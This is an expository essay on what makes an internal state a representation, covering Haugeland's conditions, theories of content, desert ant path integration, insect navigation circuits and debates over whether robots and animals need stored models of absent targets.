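# Internal states that stand in for absent features: what makes them representations and what fixes their content

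## What does it mean for an internal state to stand in for something absent?

In the philosophy of mind and cognitive science, an internal representation is a state inside a system, such as a pattern of nerve activity or a value in a computer's memory, that is about something and can be right or wrong about it. Psychologists and neuroscientists use such states to explain how animals navigate, remember and plan. Philosophers ask how a physical state could be about anything. Most who work on the problem want an answer that natural science could accept, based on causes, correlations and biological functions. Much behaviour relies on signals that arrive from a thing at the moment of action. One line of thought starts from cases where behaviour has to suit a thing from which no signal is arriving, so something inside the system has to guide the behaviour instead.

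Plants give a simple contrast. A leaf that turns with the sun needs only the light falling on it. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, in the book *On the Origin of Objects* (1996), imagined a plant with one further ability, and Keer (2019), in *The middle distance*, quotes the passage. Smith's "super-sunflower" grows among Californian redwoods. When the sun passes behind a trunk, the ordinary sunflowers of the story stop turning or droop, and they lose time reorienting once it comes out. The super-sunflower goes on rotating at about a quarter of a degree a minute, roughly the rate at which the sun crosses the sky. If a tree hides the sun for forty minutes, the sun reappears ten degrees further on, and the super-sunflower already faces it. (Smith's ordinary sunflower is partly a myth, as Smith admits: the young plants in *Multiple light signaling pathways control solar tracking in sunflowers*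 followed the sun by day and turned back at night, with no sun to turn them.)

The ordinary sunflower in the story tracks the sun directly, because a signal now arriving from the sun controls its movement. The super-sunflower has a stand-in, an internal state that guides its movement towards the sun's position in place of such a signal. Keer compares the ordinary plant to the bimetallic strip in a thermostat, which curls as it warms. Physics explains everything the strip does without treating the curl as a representation of the temperature, though one could describe it that way. Smith calls what the super-sunflower does "non-effective tracking", meaning coordination with something that is not currently affecting the system. Smith regarded this as only "the forerunner of semantics", because full-blown aboutness needs a much richer pattern of losing and regaining contact.

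Losing contact also makes a new kind of failure possible. As Toribio (1999) points out in *Extruding Intentionality from the Metaphysical Flux*, a critical review of Smith's book, nothing guarantees that the inner mechanism will keep pace with the sun once the causal link breaks. Suppose the super-sunflower's mechanism runs slow, at a fifth of a degree a minute. After forty minutes the plant has turned eight degrees and the sun has moved ten, so the mechanism is two degrees off. The ordinary sunflower ends up even further from the sun, but it has no internal state that stands in for the sun, and so no state that is wrong about the sun's position.

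A state can even be useful because it is separate from what it stands for. In another of Smith's examples, a 32-bit string is stored with a short code that records how many of its bits are ones, say nineteen. If a cosmic ray flips a bit, the string will have eighteen or twenty ones while the recorded count is still nineteen, and the mismatch reveals the error. The code would be useless for this if it changed whenever the string did, or if it drifted at random. Smith calls the useful region between rigid coupling and no relation at all "the middle distance".

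### Haugeland's three conditions

John Haugeland, another American philosopher, had drawn a similar line in the essay "Representational Genera" (1991). A reader quotes the key passage beneath Chauncey Maher's *representing plants* (2017), a blog post on whether plants have representations. Plants that follow the sun with their leaves need not represent it, Haugeland wrote, because the sun itself can guide the tracking. Where the relevant features are not always there, something else can take their place, "with the power to guide behavior in their stead". Andy Clark condensed Haugeland's account into a checklist in *Being There* (1997), which Shores (2013), in *Andy Clark. 8.2 of Being There, “What is this Thing Called Representation?”*, reproduces. A system that uses internal representations meets three conditions:

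1. Absence: it must coordinate its behaviour with features of the environment that are not always "reliably present to the system".
2. Substitution: in such cases something else stands in for the missing signal and guides behaviour.
3. Scheme: the stand-in belongs to a more general representational scheme, which makes the standing-in systematic and allows for a variety of related states.

The absence condition excludes the sun-tracking leaf because the sun is present whenever the leaf responds to it. Francisco Calvo Garzón proposed a very similar condition in a 2007 paper that *Calvo on Plant Neurobiology* (2011) quotes. He held that a state becomes representational only if it can sometimes stand for things that are "temporarily unavailable".

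A sunflower that droops when the sun is behind the redwood does not meet the substitution condition. The sun does come and go, and the plant would do better if it kept turning, but nothing inside it takes over the sun's role in guiding the stem. The same condition excludes an inner state that happens to vary with the hidden sun but has no influence on the stem. Calvo Garzón again sets a similar condition, which is that an investigator must be able to identify the physical state and its role in connecting the system's input with its output.

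The scheme condition excludes cases like gastric juice. The stomach starts to secrete juices at the sight of food, before any food has reached it. The juices prepare the body for something absent, so in a loose sense they stand in for the meal. But they do not belong to a larger set of related states, so on Haugeland's account they represent nothing. Shores contrasts them with a solar panel that has no light sensor and turns according to astronomical predictions of where the sun will be. Each pair of coordinates that drives its motor belongs to an indefinitely large set of pairs, all related by the same geometry.

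Maher doubts that Haugeland thought merely standing in for something was enough for the kind of representation the essay discusses, and the scheme condition supports that reading. It is also the condition most open to attack. Its wording can seem circular because it defines representation partly in terms of a "representational scheme" that contains other "representational states".

The condition can be restated without circularity, but it then becomes much weaker. Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation I*, describes the philosopher Ruth Millikan's minimal requirement that some possible variation in the state map onto some possible variation in what it represents. Even a metal detector meets this requirement, since whether, when and where it beeps corresponds to the presence, time and place of metal. Gastric juice meets it too, since secretion at noon or at six corresponds to food arriving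 soon afterwards. Excluding gastric juice requires a stronger condition that still does not presuppose representation.

Clark answered by treating representation as a matter of degree. Clark thought it becomes useful to talk of representation when inner states coordinate systematically with "a whole space of environmental contingencies" and other inner systems use those states as a kind of code. Clark also thought the absence condition too strict. Certain neurons in a rat's brain encode which way its head is pointing, but they may need a continuous stream of signals from the rat's body to do so. On a strict reading of Haugeland, these neurons represent nothing, even though they form an orderly code that the rest of the brain uses. Clark therefore proposed a continuum, on which the clearest cases are creatures that can use their inner codes when the target is completely absent. Less clear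 cases qualify because their inner states have the function of carrying particular information. This proposal relies on the notions of information and function, which both need definitions.

### Vehicle, content and two questions

Before either notion can help, it matters what one is asking of it. Philosophers separate a representation's vehicle from its content. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that does the representing, and the content is what the representation presents as being so, and hence the condition under which it is correct. Ryder's illustration is a bust of Julius Caesar. The vehicle is a shaped slab of marble, and what it represents is a man, who was not made of marble. In the super-sunflower the vehicle is whatever process in the tissue keeps the stem turning. Its content, if it has one, might be that the sun is now at such and such an angle. (Haugeland's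 essay has its own usage, as a footnote that Roth, in *Haugeland on Representational Genera*, quotes makes plain: "content" there means the represented object itself, as the representation presents it, whether or not it really is that way.)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) distinguishes two questions, usually called the status question and the content question. The status question is what makes a state a representation at all. The content question is what makes it represent one thing rather than another. Two botanists could agree that the super-sunflower has a representation but disagree about whether that representation is of the sun, the direction of the brightest light, or the place where it will next be warm.

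Haugeland's conditions concern whether an internal state is a representation. For what the state represents, the passage from the essay offers only the formula that the content is whatever the representation stands in for. But a redwood that hides the sun also blocks its direct light and warmth, and the plant makes up for all of these losses by turning at the same quarter of a degree a minute. Nothing in the plant's turning shows which of them the inner state stands in for.

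### Carrying information

Perhaps a state is about whatever it gives information about. A state carries information about a feature when the two are statistically dependent, so that the state reduces uncertainty about the feature. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses the standard measure, mutual information. For an internal state $R$ and a feature $Z$ it is

$$I(R,Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid R)$$

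Here $H(Z)$ is the entropy of $Z$, the average surprise at learning its value, and $H(Z \mid R)$ is the average surprise that remains once $R$ is known. In bits, the entropy is $-\sum p \log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability of each possible value.

Suppose the hidden sun is equally likely to be in the eastern or the western half of the sky, so $H(Z)$ is 1 bit. Suppose also that the plant's inner state has two settings, east and west, and that the setting matches the sun nine times in ten, whichever half the sun is in. Given the setting, the remaining uncertainty is $-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1$, or about 0.47 bits, so the state carries about 0.53 bits of information about the sun. It would carry 1 bit if the setting always matched and none if it matched only half the time.

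The measure is exact, but carrying information in this sense is far from enough to make something a representation. Yetman points out that the measure is symmetrical, so the sun's position also carries 0.53 bits about the plant's state, and nobody supposes that the sun represents the plant. Clark makes a similar point with the tides, which correlate with the moon's position, though neither represents the other.

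A worse defect is that mutual information measures how tightly two things vary together, but not whether one is wrong about the other. If the plant were rewired so that its setting was wrong nine times in ten, the mutual information would still be 0.53 bits, because an observer who knew the setting could predict the sun just as well by betting against it.

### Why causes alone leave no room for error

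Philosophers have worked out the same trouble in detail for a cruder theory, which makes content depend on causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy formulates this crude causal theory as the claim that a mental representation means that an F is present if and only if the presence of an F always causes it. Looser versions, on which an effect represents its cause, do badly at explaining what makes something a representation. Maher observes that, on these versions, a patch of thawing earth represents the rising temperature, and every speck of dust represents whatever produced it.

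The theory also fails on the content question, though more subtly. Joan has a type of belief that cats usually cause, and one evening a small fox causes it. We would naturally say that Joan is mistaken, because she believes there is a cat and there isn't one, but the theory rules this out. Since a fox has caused a belief of this type, cats do not always cause it, so it cannot mean that a cat is present. The only content left is one that covers every cause, such as "a cat or a small fox is present". That is true when the fox is there, so Joan is right. Any further mistake would widen the content in the same way, making misrepresentation, the occurrence of a representation when its content does not hold, impossible. Jerry Fodor calls this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in the content.

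The obvious repair is to count only what causes the belief in good conditions, say at close range and in daylight, which excludes the fox. But a defender of the theory must then specify which conditions are good for every representation in every creature, and defining them as "those in which only cats cause this belief" assumes the content that the theory was supposed to explain. The theory therefore needs a standard of correct operation that is independent of that content.

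The biological notion of function provides a standard that a trait can fail to meet. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped ancestral animals to survive and so explains why there are hearts now. In general, a trait's selected function is the effect for which natural selection, learning or a similar process kept it. Under Karen Neander's influential 1991 definition, which covers the case of natural selection, an item's function is to do what items of its type did that contributed to the fitness of the organism's ancestors and caused the selection of the genotype behind the item. A trait can have such a function and be unable to perform it. A pineal gland too damaged to secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, which is why the gland counts as damaged and not merely as different. The standard is descriptive, since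 it follows from what happened in the past and doesn't imply that the gland morally ought to do better. Some philosophers of biology prefer to define a part's function by what it now contributes to the workings of the whole system, and defenders of the historical definition reply that this gives no adequate account of malfunction. Malfunction matters most to teleosemantic theories, which make content depend on functions, because it allows a state to fail by a standard that its own failures do not change.

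## How does a desert ant return to a nest it cannot perceive?

Desert ants face a real version of the hypothetical super-sunflower's problem. *Cataglyphis fortis* lives on the salt pans of Tunisia and forages alone for small animals that the heat has killed. Its trips can last more than an hour and cover more than a kilometre, according to *Aggressive conflict used as landmark information in homing desert ants*, and at the end of each one the ant has to find an inconspicuous hole in flat ground. There are hardly any landmarks, and the ant gets no signal from the nest over most of the trip, yet it runs home in a nearly straight line.

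### Adding up a journey

A desert ant returns to its nest by path integration. Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Vector-based navigation in desert ants*, describe this as keeping a running record of the distance and direction to the start of the journey, based on the animal's own movements. The ant gets its heading mostly from the sun and the pattern of polarised light in the sky, and it gauges distance mostly by its strides. It uses both to maintain a home vector, which is the distance and compass direction from the ant to the nest.

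Suppose that leg $i$ of a trip has length $d_i$ and heading $\theta_i$, measured clockwise from north. With metres east as the first number and metres north as the second, the home vector is

$$\mathbf{h} = -\sum_i d_i\,(\sin\theta_i,\ \cos\theta_i)$$

An ant that walks 3 m east and then 4 m north has the home vector $(-3, -4)$. This vector is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$ m long and points $\arctan(3/4) \approx 37$ degrees west of south. The ant walked 7 m out but can return in 5 m. It doesn't have to remember the two parts of its walk, because a running total of its displacement is enough.

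If someone carries the ant 10 m east before it sets off for home, the total should stay the same, because the ant doesn't walk while being carried. The ant should then run 5 m at 37 degrees west of south and start searching 10 m east of the nest.

### Moving the ant

Ants displaced to unfamiliar ground run parallel to their normal route home for about the expected distance, then search around the place where the nest would have been. Biologists from Zurich tracked such searches in Tunisia and published the results in 1981. A searching ant runs in increasingly large loops and keeps returning to the point where it began. After an hour, ants of one species had walked more than a kilometre, and the search covered about 10,000 square metres, still centred on that point. The biologists reproduced this pattern with a model in which the nest is most likely to be at the centre, and each pass over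 a spot lowers the probability that the nest is there, but never to zero. Ants also search more widely after longer trips, when more error has built up. *Uncertainty about nest position influences systematic search strategies in desert ants* (2006) set out to explain this.

Voegeli and colleagues recount an experiment in which Knaden and Wehner moved ants from a feeder directly to their own nest entrance, with the nest's smell, the small landmarks around it and nestmates running in and out. Instead of going in, the ants ran away from the nest, in the direction that would have taken them home from the feeder. The home vector resets to zero only when the ant is inside the nest.

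Familiar ground does not always override the vector either. *Ant Navigation* describes ants that were caught halfway home and released at a spot they had passed on the way out. They immediately set off in the direction of their remaining vector, just as they did in unknown territory.

Ants can sometimes perceive the nest. Near home they can use its smell, and *How the desert ant Cataglyphis fortis uses its nest hill for homing* concerns the mound that some nests have. Researchers studying the vector therefore have to remove or control these other cues. For *Context-dependent influence of path integration on nest plume following in desert ants*, researchers flattened the nest hill, gave the ants a day to get used to the change, and set the feeder 12 m away at right angles to the wind.

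### Changing the ant's legs

Displacement moves the ant without changing its measurements, but another experiment interfered with how it measures distance. According to *Estimation of homing distance in desert ants*, Wittlinger and colleagues (2006) showed that the ant measures distance by its strides. They trained ants to walk 10 m from the nest to a feeder along a straight metal channel that hid everything except a strip of sky. At the feeder, they glued pig bristles to the legs of some ants to make stilts and cut the legs of others short to make stumps. Each ant then took a piece of food into a parallel channel, and the team recorded where it stopped running and started to pace back and forth.

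Each group had 25 ants. Ants with normal legs centred their search at a median of 10.20 m. Ants on stilts overshot to 15.30 m, and ants on stumps stopped at 5.75 m. The team then returned the altered ants to the nest and tested them again after they had walked out to the feeder on their altered legs. This time the ants on stilts searched at 10.55 m and those on stumps at 10.25 m, because they had used the same stride length in both directions.

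A timer would not explain the overshoot. Ants on stilts walked slightly more slowly than normal ants, at 0.29 m per second against 0.31, so an ant that ran home for a fixed time would have stopped short. But the size of the overshoot is harder to account for. Films of other ants gave average strides of 14.8 mm on stilts, 13.0 mm on normal legs and 8.6 mm on stumps. Scaling the normal ants' 10.20 m by those strides predicts about 11.6 m for stilts and 6.7 m for stumps. The prediction for stumps is roughly right, but the one for stilts is well short of the observed 15.30 m. The team raised its prediction for stilts to 14.25 m by assuming the stride length of ants running at 0.48 m per second, much faster than the ants on stilts walked. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that ants use their strides to measure distance, but weaker evidence about how they do so.

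*Estimation of homing distance in desert ants* describes the gauge as taking account of stride length, which varies with speed and load, as well as the number of steps. The ants also correct for hills. In work that *Path integration in a three-dimensional world* reviews, ants trained over a series of hills walked 10 m to reach a feeder 6 m away horizontally. When tested on flat ground, they searched at 5 m or less. They did so even after the experimenters had shaved or immobilised the sense organs thought to detect slopes, so it is unclear how they make the correction.

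### Why the errors look like misrepresentation

It is natural to say that the ant carried 10 m east is wrong about where its nest is. Its compass and stride gauge both work, its vector is the correct sum of the legs it walked, and it follows that vector accurately, yet it ends up searching in loops around an empty patch of salt. If we describe the vector as giving the nest's location, we can explain why the search is centred there and in what sense it is in the wrong place.

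The ant on stilts makes a different error. Its vector is accurate at the feeder, because it walked out on normal legs, but on the way back each long stride reduces the vector by too little, so the error grows. When the ant has covered the right distance, its vector still points to a nest some metres ahead.

A sceptic can explain the ant's behaviour without mentioning error. Strides increase an internal quantity on the way out and reduce it on the way back, and the ant starts to loop when the quantity reaches zero. That causal account is complete, like the physical account of the thermostat's metal strip. Some philosophers accept that the state guides the ant but still resist calling it a representation. Tyler Burge, for example, denies that such states are perceptual representations.

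### Heading and home in the insect brain

An insect's sense of direction depends on the central complex, a group of structures in the middle of its brain. *Reinforcement learning as a robotics-inspired framework for insect navigation* summarises a model of path integration that Stone and colleagues based on the anatomy of this region in bees. One set of cells, TB1, forms a compass. Its eight columns in each half of the brain have preferred directions 45 degrees apart, and activity across them follows a wave that peaks at the current heading. A second set, CPU4, accumulates a speed signal modulated by heading.

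Adding waves of this kind adds vectors. In a simplified version, a leg of length $d$ and heading $\theta$ adds $d\cos(\theta - \theta_j)$ to the cell whose preferred direction is $\theta_j$. After 3 m east and 4 m north, the east cell is at 3, the north cell at 4 and the north-east cell at about 4.95. The eight values trace a wave with a height of 5 and a peak about 37 degrees east of north. The height gives the ant's distance from the nest in metres and the peak gives its direction from the nest, so home is 5 m away in the opposite direction.

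Cooling can disturb the ant's own store. Pisokas, Rossler and colleagues, in *Anesthesia disrupts distance, but not direction, of path integration memory*, knocked ants out by cooling them and released them after they had recovered. The ants ran in the right direction but began searching too early. A single store of both distance and direction would produce this result if every value in the wave shrank by half, because the 5 m vector would become a 2.5 m vector with its direction unchanged. The result therefore doesn't require two separate memories. Yilmaz, Gagnon and colleagues (2022), in *Cold-induced anesthesia impairs path integration memory in dung beetles*, found that cooling also damages the memory in another insect.

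The most direct recordings come from fruit flies. In *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila*, Siliciano, Minni and colleagues (2026) tethered flies on a floating ball in the dark, facing a stream of air whose direction changed as they turned. The air smelled of cider vinegar whenever a fly was inside a virtual corridor 50 mm wide. The flies advanced along one edge of the corridor, repeatedly leaving it and coming back, sometimes after walking hundreds of millimetres away. Outside the corridor, they could get their heading from the wind, but not the corridor's location.

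The team recorded two groups of cells at once in six flies. EPG cells carry the fly's heading as a patch of activity that moves around a ring as the fly turns, and FC2 cells carry a goal direction. When the fly was outside the corridor and could not smell its edge, the FC2 activity shifted towards the edge several seconds before the fly turned that way. Silencing either group with light impaired the returns. Earlier researchers had used light to impose an arbitrary goal direction on the FC2 cells, and the flies corrected their course to match it.

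A third group of neurons, PFL3, steers by comparing the two directions. Rockefeller University's *How fruit flies control the brain's "steering wheel"* describes how these cells receive both heading and goal signals and influence the motor system. *A framework for constructing insect steering circuits* explains how the comparison works: the goal signal changes the balance between paired steering neurons, and the imbalance turns the insect left or right.

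A fly can keep the same goal for a long time. In *Drosophila maintain a consistent navigational goal angle for days to weeks* (2025), flies often walked in one direction relative to a single visual cue, corrected for rotations the experimenters imposed, and resumed the same direction after twelve hours in darkness. Researchers still disagree about how the cells hold a goal. In one 2025 model, a loop of cells keeps itself active. *How the fly holds a single goal* (2026) argues instead for normalization, in which the circuit scales activity across the FC2 cells but, unlike the compass, does not select a single winner.

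None of this is a recording of an ant's home vector. The flies in the odour experiment stored a direction and apparently no distance. When Siliciano and colleagues removed a corridor that flies had tracked for ten minutes, the flies kept walking in the direction that had previously led back to it, without stopping to search at a particular spot as a displaced ant does.

### Haugeland's conditions and what they leave open

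The ant's home vector meets the absence condition, since no signal from the nest reaches the ant on most of the journey home. (The sky is present throughout, so the ant's sense of its own heading may well be direct tracking.) But the vector does more than stand in for missing signals, because it continues to guide ants at their own nest entrance, where signals from the nest are plentiful.

The substitution condition requires that the stand-in guide behaviour. Altering an ant's legs or exposing it to cold changes how far it runs, and a change to the vector explains both effects. The fly experiments show that altering the corresponding kind of cell changes where the fly goes.

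The ant meets the scheme condition much better than gastric juice does. Its possible vectors form a continuous range related by geometry, and it can reuse them. After returning home, it keeps the last vector in long-term memory and can follow it in reverse to the same feeding place days later. Voegeli and colleagues tested whether ants could also combine two such memories. They trained ants to visit feeder A, 4.5 m from the nest, and feeder B, 5.7 m away in a channel at 45 degrees to the first. The direct route between the feeders, which no ant had walked, was 4.1 m. They then removed feeder A and let each ant search in a new channel along that route. Of 60 ants, 40 made their first U-turn on the side where B lay, a split that would arise by chance less than 2% of the time, and the group's searching spread towards B. Of 17 ants that knew only feeder A, eight turned first on the left and nine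 on the right. However, an ant in a channel has only two directions to choose from.

The ants also made systematic errors in this experiment. Walls that leave only a strip of sky visible distort the ant's compass by an amount that depends on the time of day. The team calculated from earlier measurements that ants trained with B on the left should place it 2.3 m from A at 12:15 and 5.6 m away two hours later. The ants' searches peaked closer to these distorted positions than to the true one.

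So the vector meets the conditions for being a stand-in, but what it stands in for is still open. Several contents fit the way it works, and the same ant's vector could be accurate under one and inaccurate under another.

| Supposed content | Ant carried 10 m east | Ant on stilts, passing the nest's true distance |
|---|---|---|
| The nest is this far away, in this direction | False | False |
| I have walked this far from the start, in this direction | True | False |
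| I have taken this many more steps out than back | True | True |
| Run this far in this direction, then search | Carried out | Carried out if measured in metres, not yet if in strides |

The hill experiments are evidence against a plain total of ground covered, and the ants' allowance for stride length is evidence against a plain total of steps, but either could still be the content if it included a correction. The last row is a command, which an ant can carry out or fail to carry out but which cannot be true or false, so on that reading the displaced ant makes no mistake. The command reading has to explain how an ant can use one stored vector to run home, to go back to the feeder and to find a new route between feeders. A defender can answer that other parts of the brain turn the stored value into a different command each time. There is also an alternative to the nest reading, since the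 vector could equally be about the place where it was last set to zero, which is always the nest for an ant that nobody has interfered with.

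## When must a system represent a feature instead of responding to it directly?

A desert ant on a salt pan must rely almost entirely on its stored home vector to judge how far away the nest is. In most tasks, an agent can sense more of what it needs to know. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought that intelligent behaviour in general could do without stored models of the surroundings, and his slogan was that the world is its own best model. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes mobile robots that ran unsupervised in ordinary offices. A conventional robot of the time built a model of the room, planned a route through the model and then carried out the plan. Brooks instead assembled each robot from "activity producers" that worked in parallel, each with its own direct link to the world through sensing and acting. One can steer away from whatever is close while another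 heads for open space. Neither needs a map, because the robot can look again a moment later.

### Representation-hungry problems

In 1994 Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio replied that the robots had faced the wrong kind of problem to prove a general point. Wherever the robots succeeded, a signal in the environment could drive their behaviour. Clark and Toribio called a problem "representation-hungry" if no such signal is available, either because the target is absent or because it is "abstract". Facchin's *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge* reconstructs their argument in detail before attacking it.

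Clark and Toribio's example of an absent target comes from macaques. Support from a high-ranking female often decides a fight, and she tends to support monkeys that groom her. Other macaques avoid contests with a monkey they have seen grooming her, even long after the grooming has stopped. When a macaque backs down, the grooming is over and the fight in which the female would intervene has not happened. Clark and Toribio thought that, at first sight, a good explanation would have to mention some representation of the social hierarchy and some memory of who groomed whom.

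An abstract target does produce signals, but they vary widely from one instance to the next. Facchin's example is the set of things that belong to the pope. A ring, a robe and a staff reflect quite different patterns of light, and nothing in the light marks any of them as the pope's. To treat them alike, a system has to group very different inputs together, and Clark and Toribio thought the inner state that did this would look a lot like a representation.

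They made an empirical claim about the evidence in 1994. Nobody had explained object recognition or reasoning about what might have been without appealing to representations, so success with office robots did not justify the conclusion that cognition in general does without them. They allowed that these abilities could turn out to have an "unexpected, representation-free, kind of explanation". Some later critics have read the argument as a conceptual proof that representations are necessary, and Facchin rightly corrects them.

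Absent targets make a stronger case for representation than unruly ones, because no rule applied to the present signal can recover information that the signal doesn't contain. When a target is merely unruly, the information is in the signal, however scrambled, and a fixed rule that leads from input to action could in principle extract it. Facchin cites a neural network from 1988 that learned to tell undersea mines from rocks by their sonar echoes. No single feature of an echo separates the two, yet the network sorted them accurately even in a version with no hidden layer (no units between input and output), which is where philosophers usually look for representations in such networks. The firing rate of a car's spark plugs, an example Facchin takes from William Ramsey, likewise responds to a mixed collection of pedal and cruise-control positions, but few people would say that the engine represents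 what those positions have in common.

### A maze that needs one bit

The simplest task with an absent target uses a T-shaped maze. A robot starts at the foot of the T and passes a light that is equally likely to be on its left or its right. The light shows which arm holds the reward. By the time the robot reaches the junction, the light is out of view, and the junction looks the same on every trial.

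Call a robot memoryless if its action depends only on what its sensors now detect. Since the junction always looks the same, a memoryless robot must turn left there with some fixed probability $q$. It succeeds with probability $q$ when the reward is on the left and $1-q$ when it is on the right, so its overall success rate is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

No choice of $q$ helps. A robot succeeds every time if it can set one internal switch when it passes the light and read that switch at the junction.

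A result in information theory called Fano's inequality gives the requirement for success rates in between. Let $Z$ be the rewarded arm, with $k$ equally likely possibilities, and let $M$ be everything that is available to guide the robot's choice. If the robot chooses wrongly with probability $e$, then

$$I(M,Z) \ge \log_2 k - h(e) - e\log_2(k-1)$$

where $h(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$. With two arms the last term is zero. For 90 per cent success, $e$ is 0.1 and $h(e)$ is about 0.47, so $M$ must carry at least 0.53 bits about the rewarded arm. (The figure is the same as for the two-setting super-sunflower.) A switch that sometimes flips by accident could supply it.

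The argument depends on the robot having only one chance. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, gives an example with three places, the first two of which look identical. To reach the third, an agent must act differently in the first and second. A memoryless agent with a fixed rule does the same thing in both and never arrives, but a memoryless agent that acts at random eventually arrives with probability one. Similarly, a robot that could back out of the wrong arm and try again would find the reward by tossing a coin at each visit to the junction, in two tries on average. So a target's absence makes stored information necessary only when mistakes carry a penalty.

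### Memory in the robot's position

Fano's inequality sets a minimum for the information in $M$, but $M$ need not be inside the robot. Suppose the robot steers towards the light while the light is visible, then follows the nearest wall. If the light was on the left, the robot reaches the junction along the left wall and follows that wall into the left arm. It needs no switch because its position in the corridor stores the bit, and at every moment it responds only to what it is sensing.

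*Cognitive Offloading Does Not Prevent but Rather Promotes Cognitive Development* (Carvalho and Nolfi, 2016) credits the discovery of this solution to an earlier study. The robot that uses it does not track the reward directly, since no signal from the reward reaches it before it turns. It also has no stand-in, if a stand-in has to be an internal state, but its position serves the same function externally. Strictly, the premise that the junction looks the same either way no longer holds, but this is a result of where the robot itself drove.

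Carvalho and Nolfi wanted to know how far this strategy extends. They simulated a small wheeled robot in a double T-maze, where the central corridor led to a junction and each arm led to another. Two green objects stood along the corridor, each on the left or the right. The first object's side indicated which way to turn at the first junction, and the second object's side indicated which way to turn at the second, so there were four possible destinations. Corridor lengths and the robot's starting position varied from trial to trial. A neural network controlled each robot, and the networks improved through simulated evolution, in which mutated copies replaced the worst performers.

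Carvalho and Nolfi compared three designs. In the simplest, sensors connected straight to motors, so the robot always responded the same way to the same sensor readings. The second added six internal neurons whose activity depended partly on their own previous activity. The third also connected these neurons to one another. They ran the evolution ten times with each design and tested the best robots over 600 trials.

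| Design | Success of the best robot |
|---|---|
| Sensors connected straight to motors | 71.7% |
| Internal neurons that retain activity | 92.8% |
| Internal neurons that retain activity and connect to one another | 96.3% |

The robot had no internal memory, yet it succeeded in 71.7% of trials, where guessing would succeed in a quarter. It did so because the green objects shifted its path. After two objects on the right, it reached the end of the corridor far to the right, and after one on the right and then one on the left, it arrived near the middle. Its position affected what it sensed at the first junction, how tightly it turned, and so which side of the next corridor it ended up on. If nothing further along the maze revealed the target, Fano's inequality implies that the robot's position and heading carried at least 0.69 of the 2 bits needed to specify a destination. But this store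 was unreliable, and when the correct route was left and then right, the robot often went somewhere else.

The gap between the best robots is good evidence that internal states can add something that position alone did not in this maze. It is weaker evidence about what evolution tends to produce, because only a minority of runs yielded a nearly perfect robot, and the three designs did not differ significantly over all ten runs. Carvalho and Nolfi found that the robots with internal neurons also used their positions. Easy reactive solutions helped memory evolve here, since a robot that already got most of the way by staying close to walls could add an internal correction without starting again. Other researchers had expected such solutions to block the evolution of memory.

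### Does the environment usually supply the information?

Facchin uses cases like these to argue more generally that Clark and Toribio's challenge relies on an unstated assumption that when a target gives no usable signal, the rest of the environment usually gives no usable information about it either. Without that assumption, a target's absence is no reason to expect a representation of it.

One counterexample is a traveller, Benedetta, who lands at Malpensa airport on her first visit to Milan and wants to see the cathedral. It is too far away to see, and she has never learned the way. She follows signs to the train, changes to the yellow metro line, counts three stops, climbs the stairs and finds the cathedral in front of her. At each stage she could also have asked someone or looked at her phone.

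People arrange their surroundings so that they can respond to a feature directly instead of representing it. Expert bartenders line up differently shaped glasses in the order of the drinks, so the row preserves the order for them. Several species of wasp similarly put a chemical mark on places they have already searched, and can check for the mark instead of remembering the place. Even bacteria and yeasts prepare for a coming stress by responding to an earlier event that regularly precedes it.

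Facchin treats the macaques similarly. Monkeys that are close allies forage and sleep near each other, and dominant animals often give signals so plain that untrained human observers can read them. A macaque could therefore learn to associate a monkey with a powerful female it is often seen beside, and avoid both, without representing the hierarchy. Comparative psychologists normally prefer an associative explanation if it accounts for the behaviour, and Facchin concludes that anyone who proposes a representation must show that association is not enough.

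These examples refute the idea that an absent target always calls for an inner representation, but Clark and Toribio never said that it did. They were replying to people who inferred from a handful of robots that cognition needs no representations at all. To resist that inference, they don't need environments to be uninformative in general. They need only some abilities that animals or people exercise when the environment is no help, and there are plausible candidates:

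- A dreamer takes in almost nothing relevant from the bedroom.
- Someone can recall a childhood holiday when nothing in sight is a reminder of it.
- A shopper who buys beans for tomorrow's coffee deals with shelves and labels, but none of them specifies what the shopper will want in the morning. A written list would, though somebody has to think of the coffee before writing the list.

Facchin answers that dreaming is exceptional, since people rarely think so passively or with so little around them to use. On recall, Facchin replies that a case where the environment supplies nothing does not restore the assumption that environments generally supply nothing. For planning and imagination, Facchin points to accounts that try to explain them without representations. With these answers, Facchin can defend the narrow conclusion that the assumption is false as a generalisation. They don't supply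 what Clark and Toribio asked for, and Facchin says the aim is to defuse the challenge, not to show that representations don't exist.

The examples also differ in when the information is available. In the T-maze, the robot sees the light, but the light is gone when the robot has to turn. Glasses on a bar and scent on a leaf last until someone needs them. But when Benedetta counts three stops, she has to retain the count from one station to the next. If she read the station names instead, she would still have to remember which name she was looking for. A displaced desert ant has no signs to read. Even on the associative account of the macaques, if a monkey learned the association yesterday, something in the monkey must have lasted overnight. Calling it an association leaves open whether it is a representation, but the information is still missing from the environment.

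Facchin also somewhat overstates the evidence from the maze robots. He lists Carvalho and Nolfi's study among work on robots that solve fairly complex T-mazes without any memory store. But in the double maze, the best memoryless robot went wrong more than a quarter of the time, while robots with internal states performed almost perfectly.

Facchin also grants the assumption and argues against the representationalists from their own theories. Most of them hold that even ordinary vision has unruly targets. A round patch on the retina could come from a ball of a certain size or from one twice as large and twice as far away, so the patch alone does not determine what is there. They also hold that signals from a moving limb reach the brain too late to guide a fast movement, which in effect makes the body absent. If so, coordinating sight with movement is already representation-hungry. But Clark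 and Toribio concede that Brooks's robots coordinate sensing with movement without representations. By their own standards, then, the challenge has already been met.

This is a fair objection to anyone who holds all of those views without qualification. A representationalist can answer it by specifying which tasks require representation. A robot that swerves when its sonar returns a strong echo does not work out the obstacle's size, and it may move slowly enough that late signals don't matter. Its success shows that some coordination needs no representation, but it leaves open how a person catches a ball.

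### Regulators and internal models

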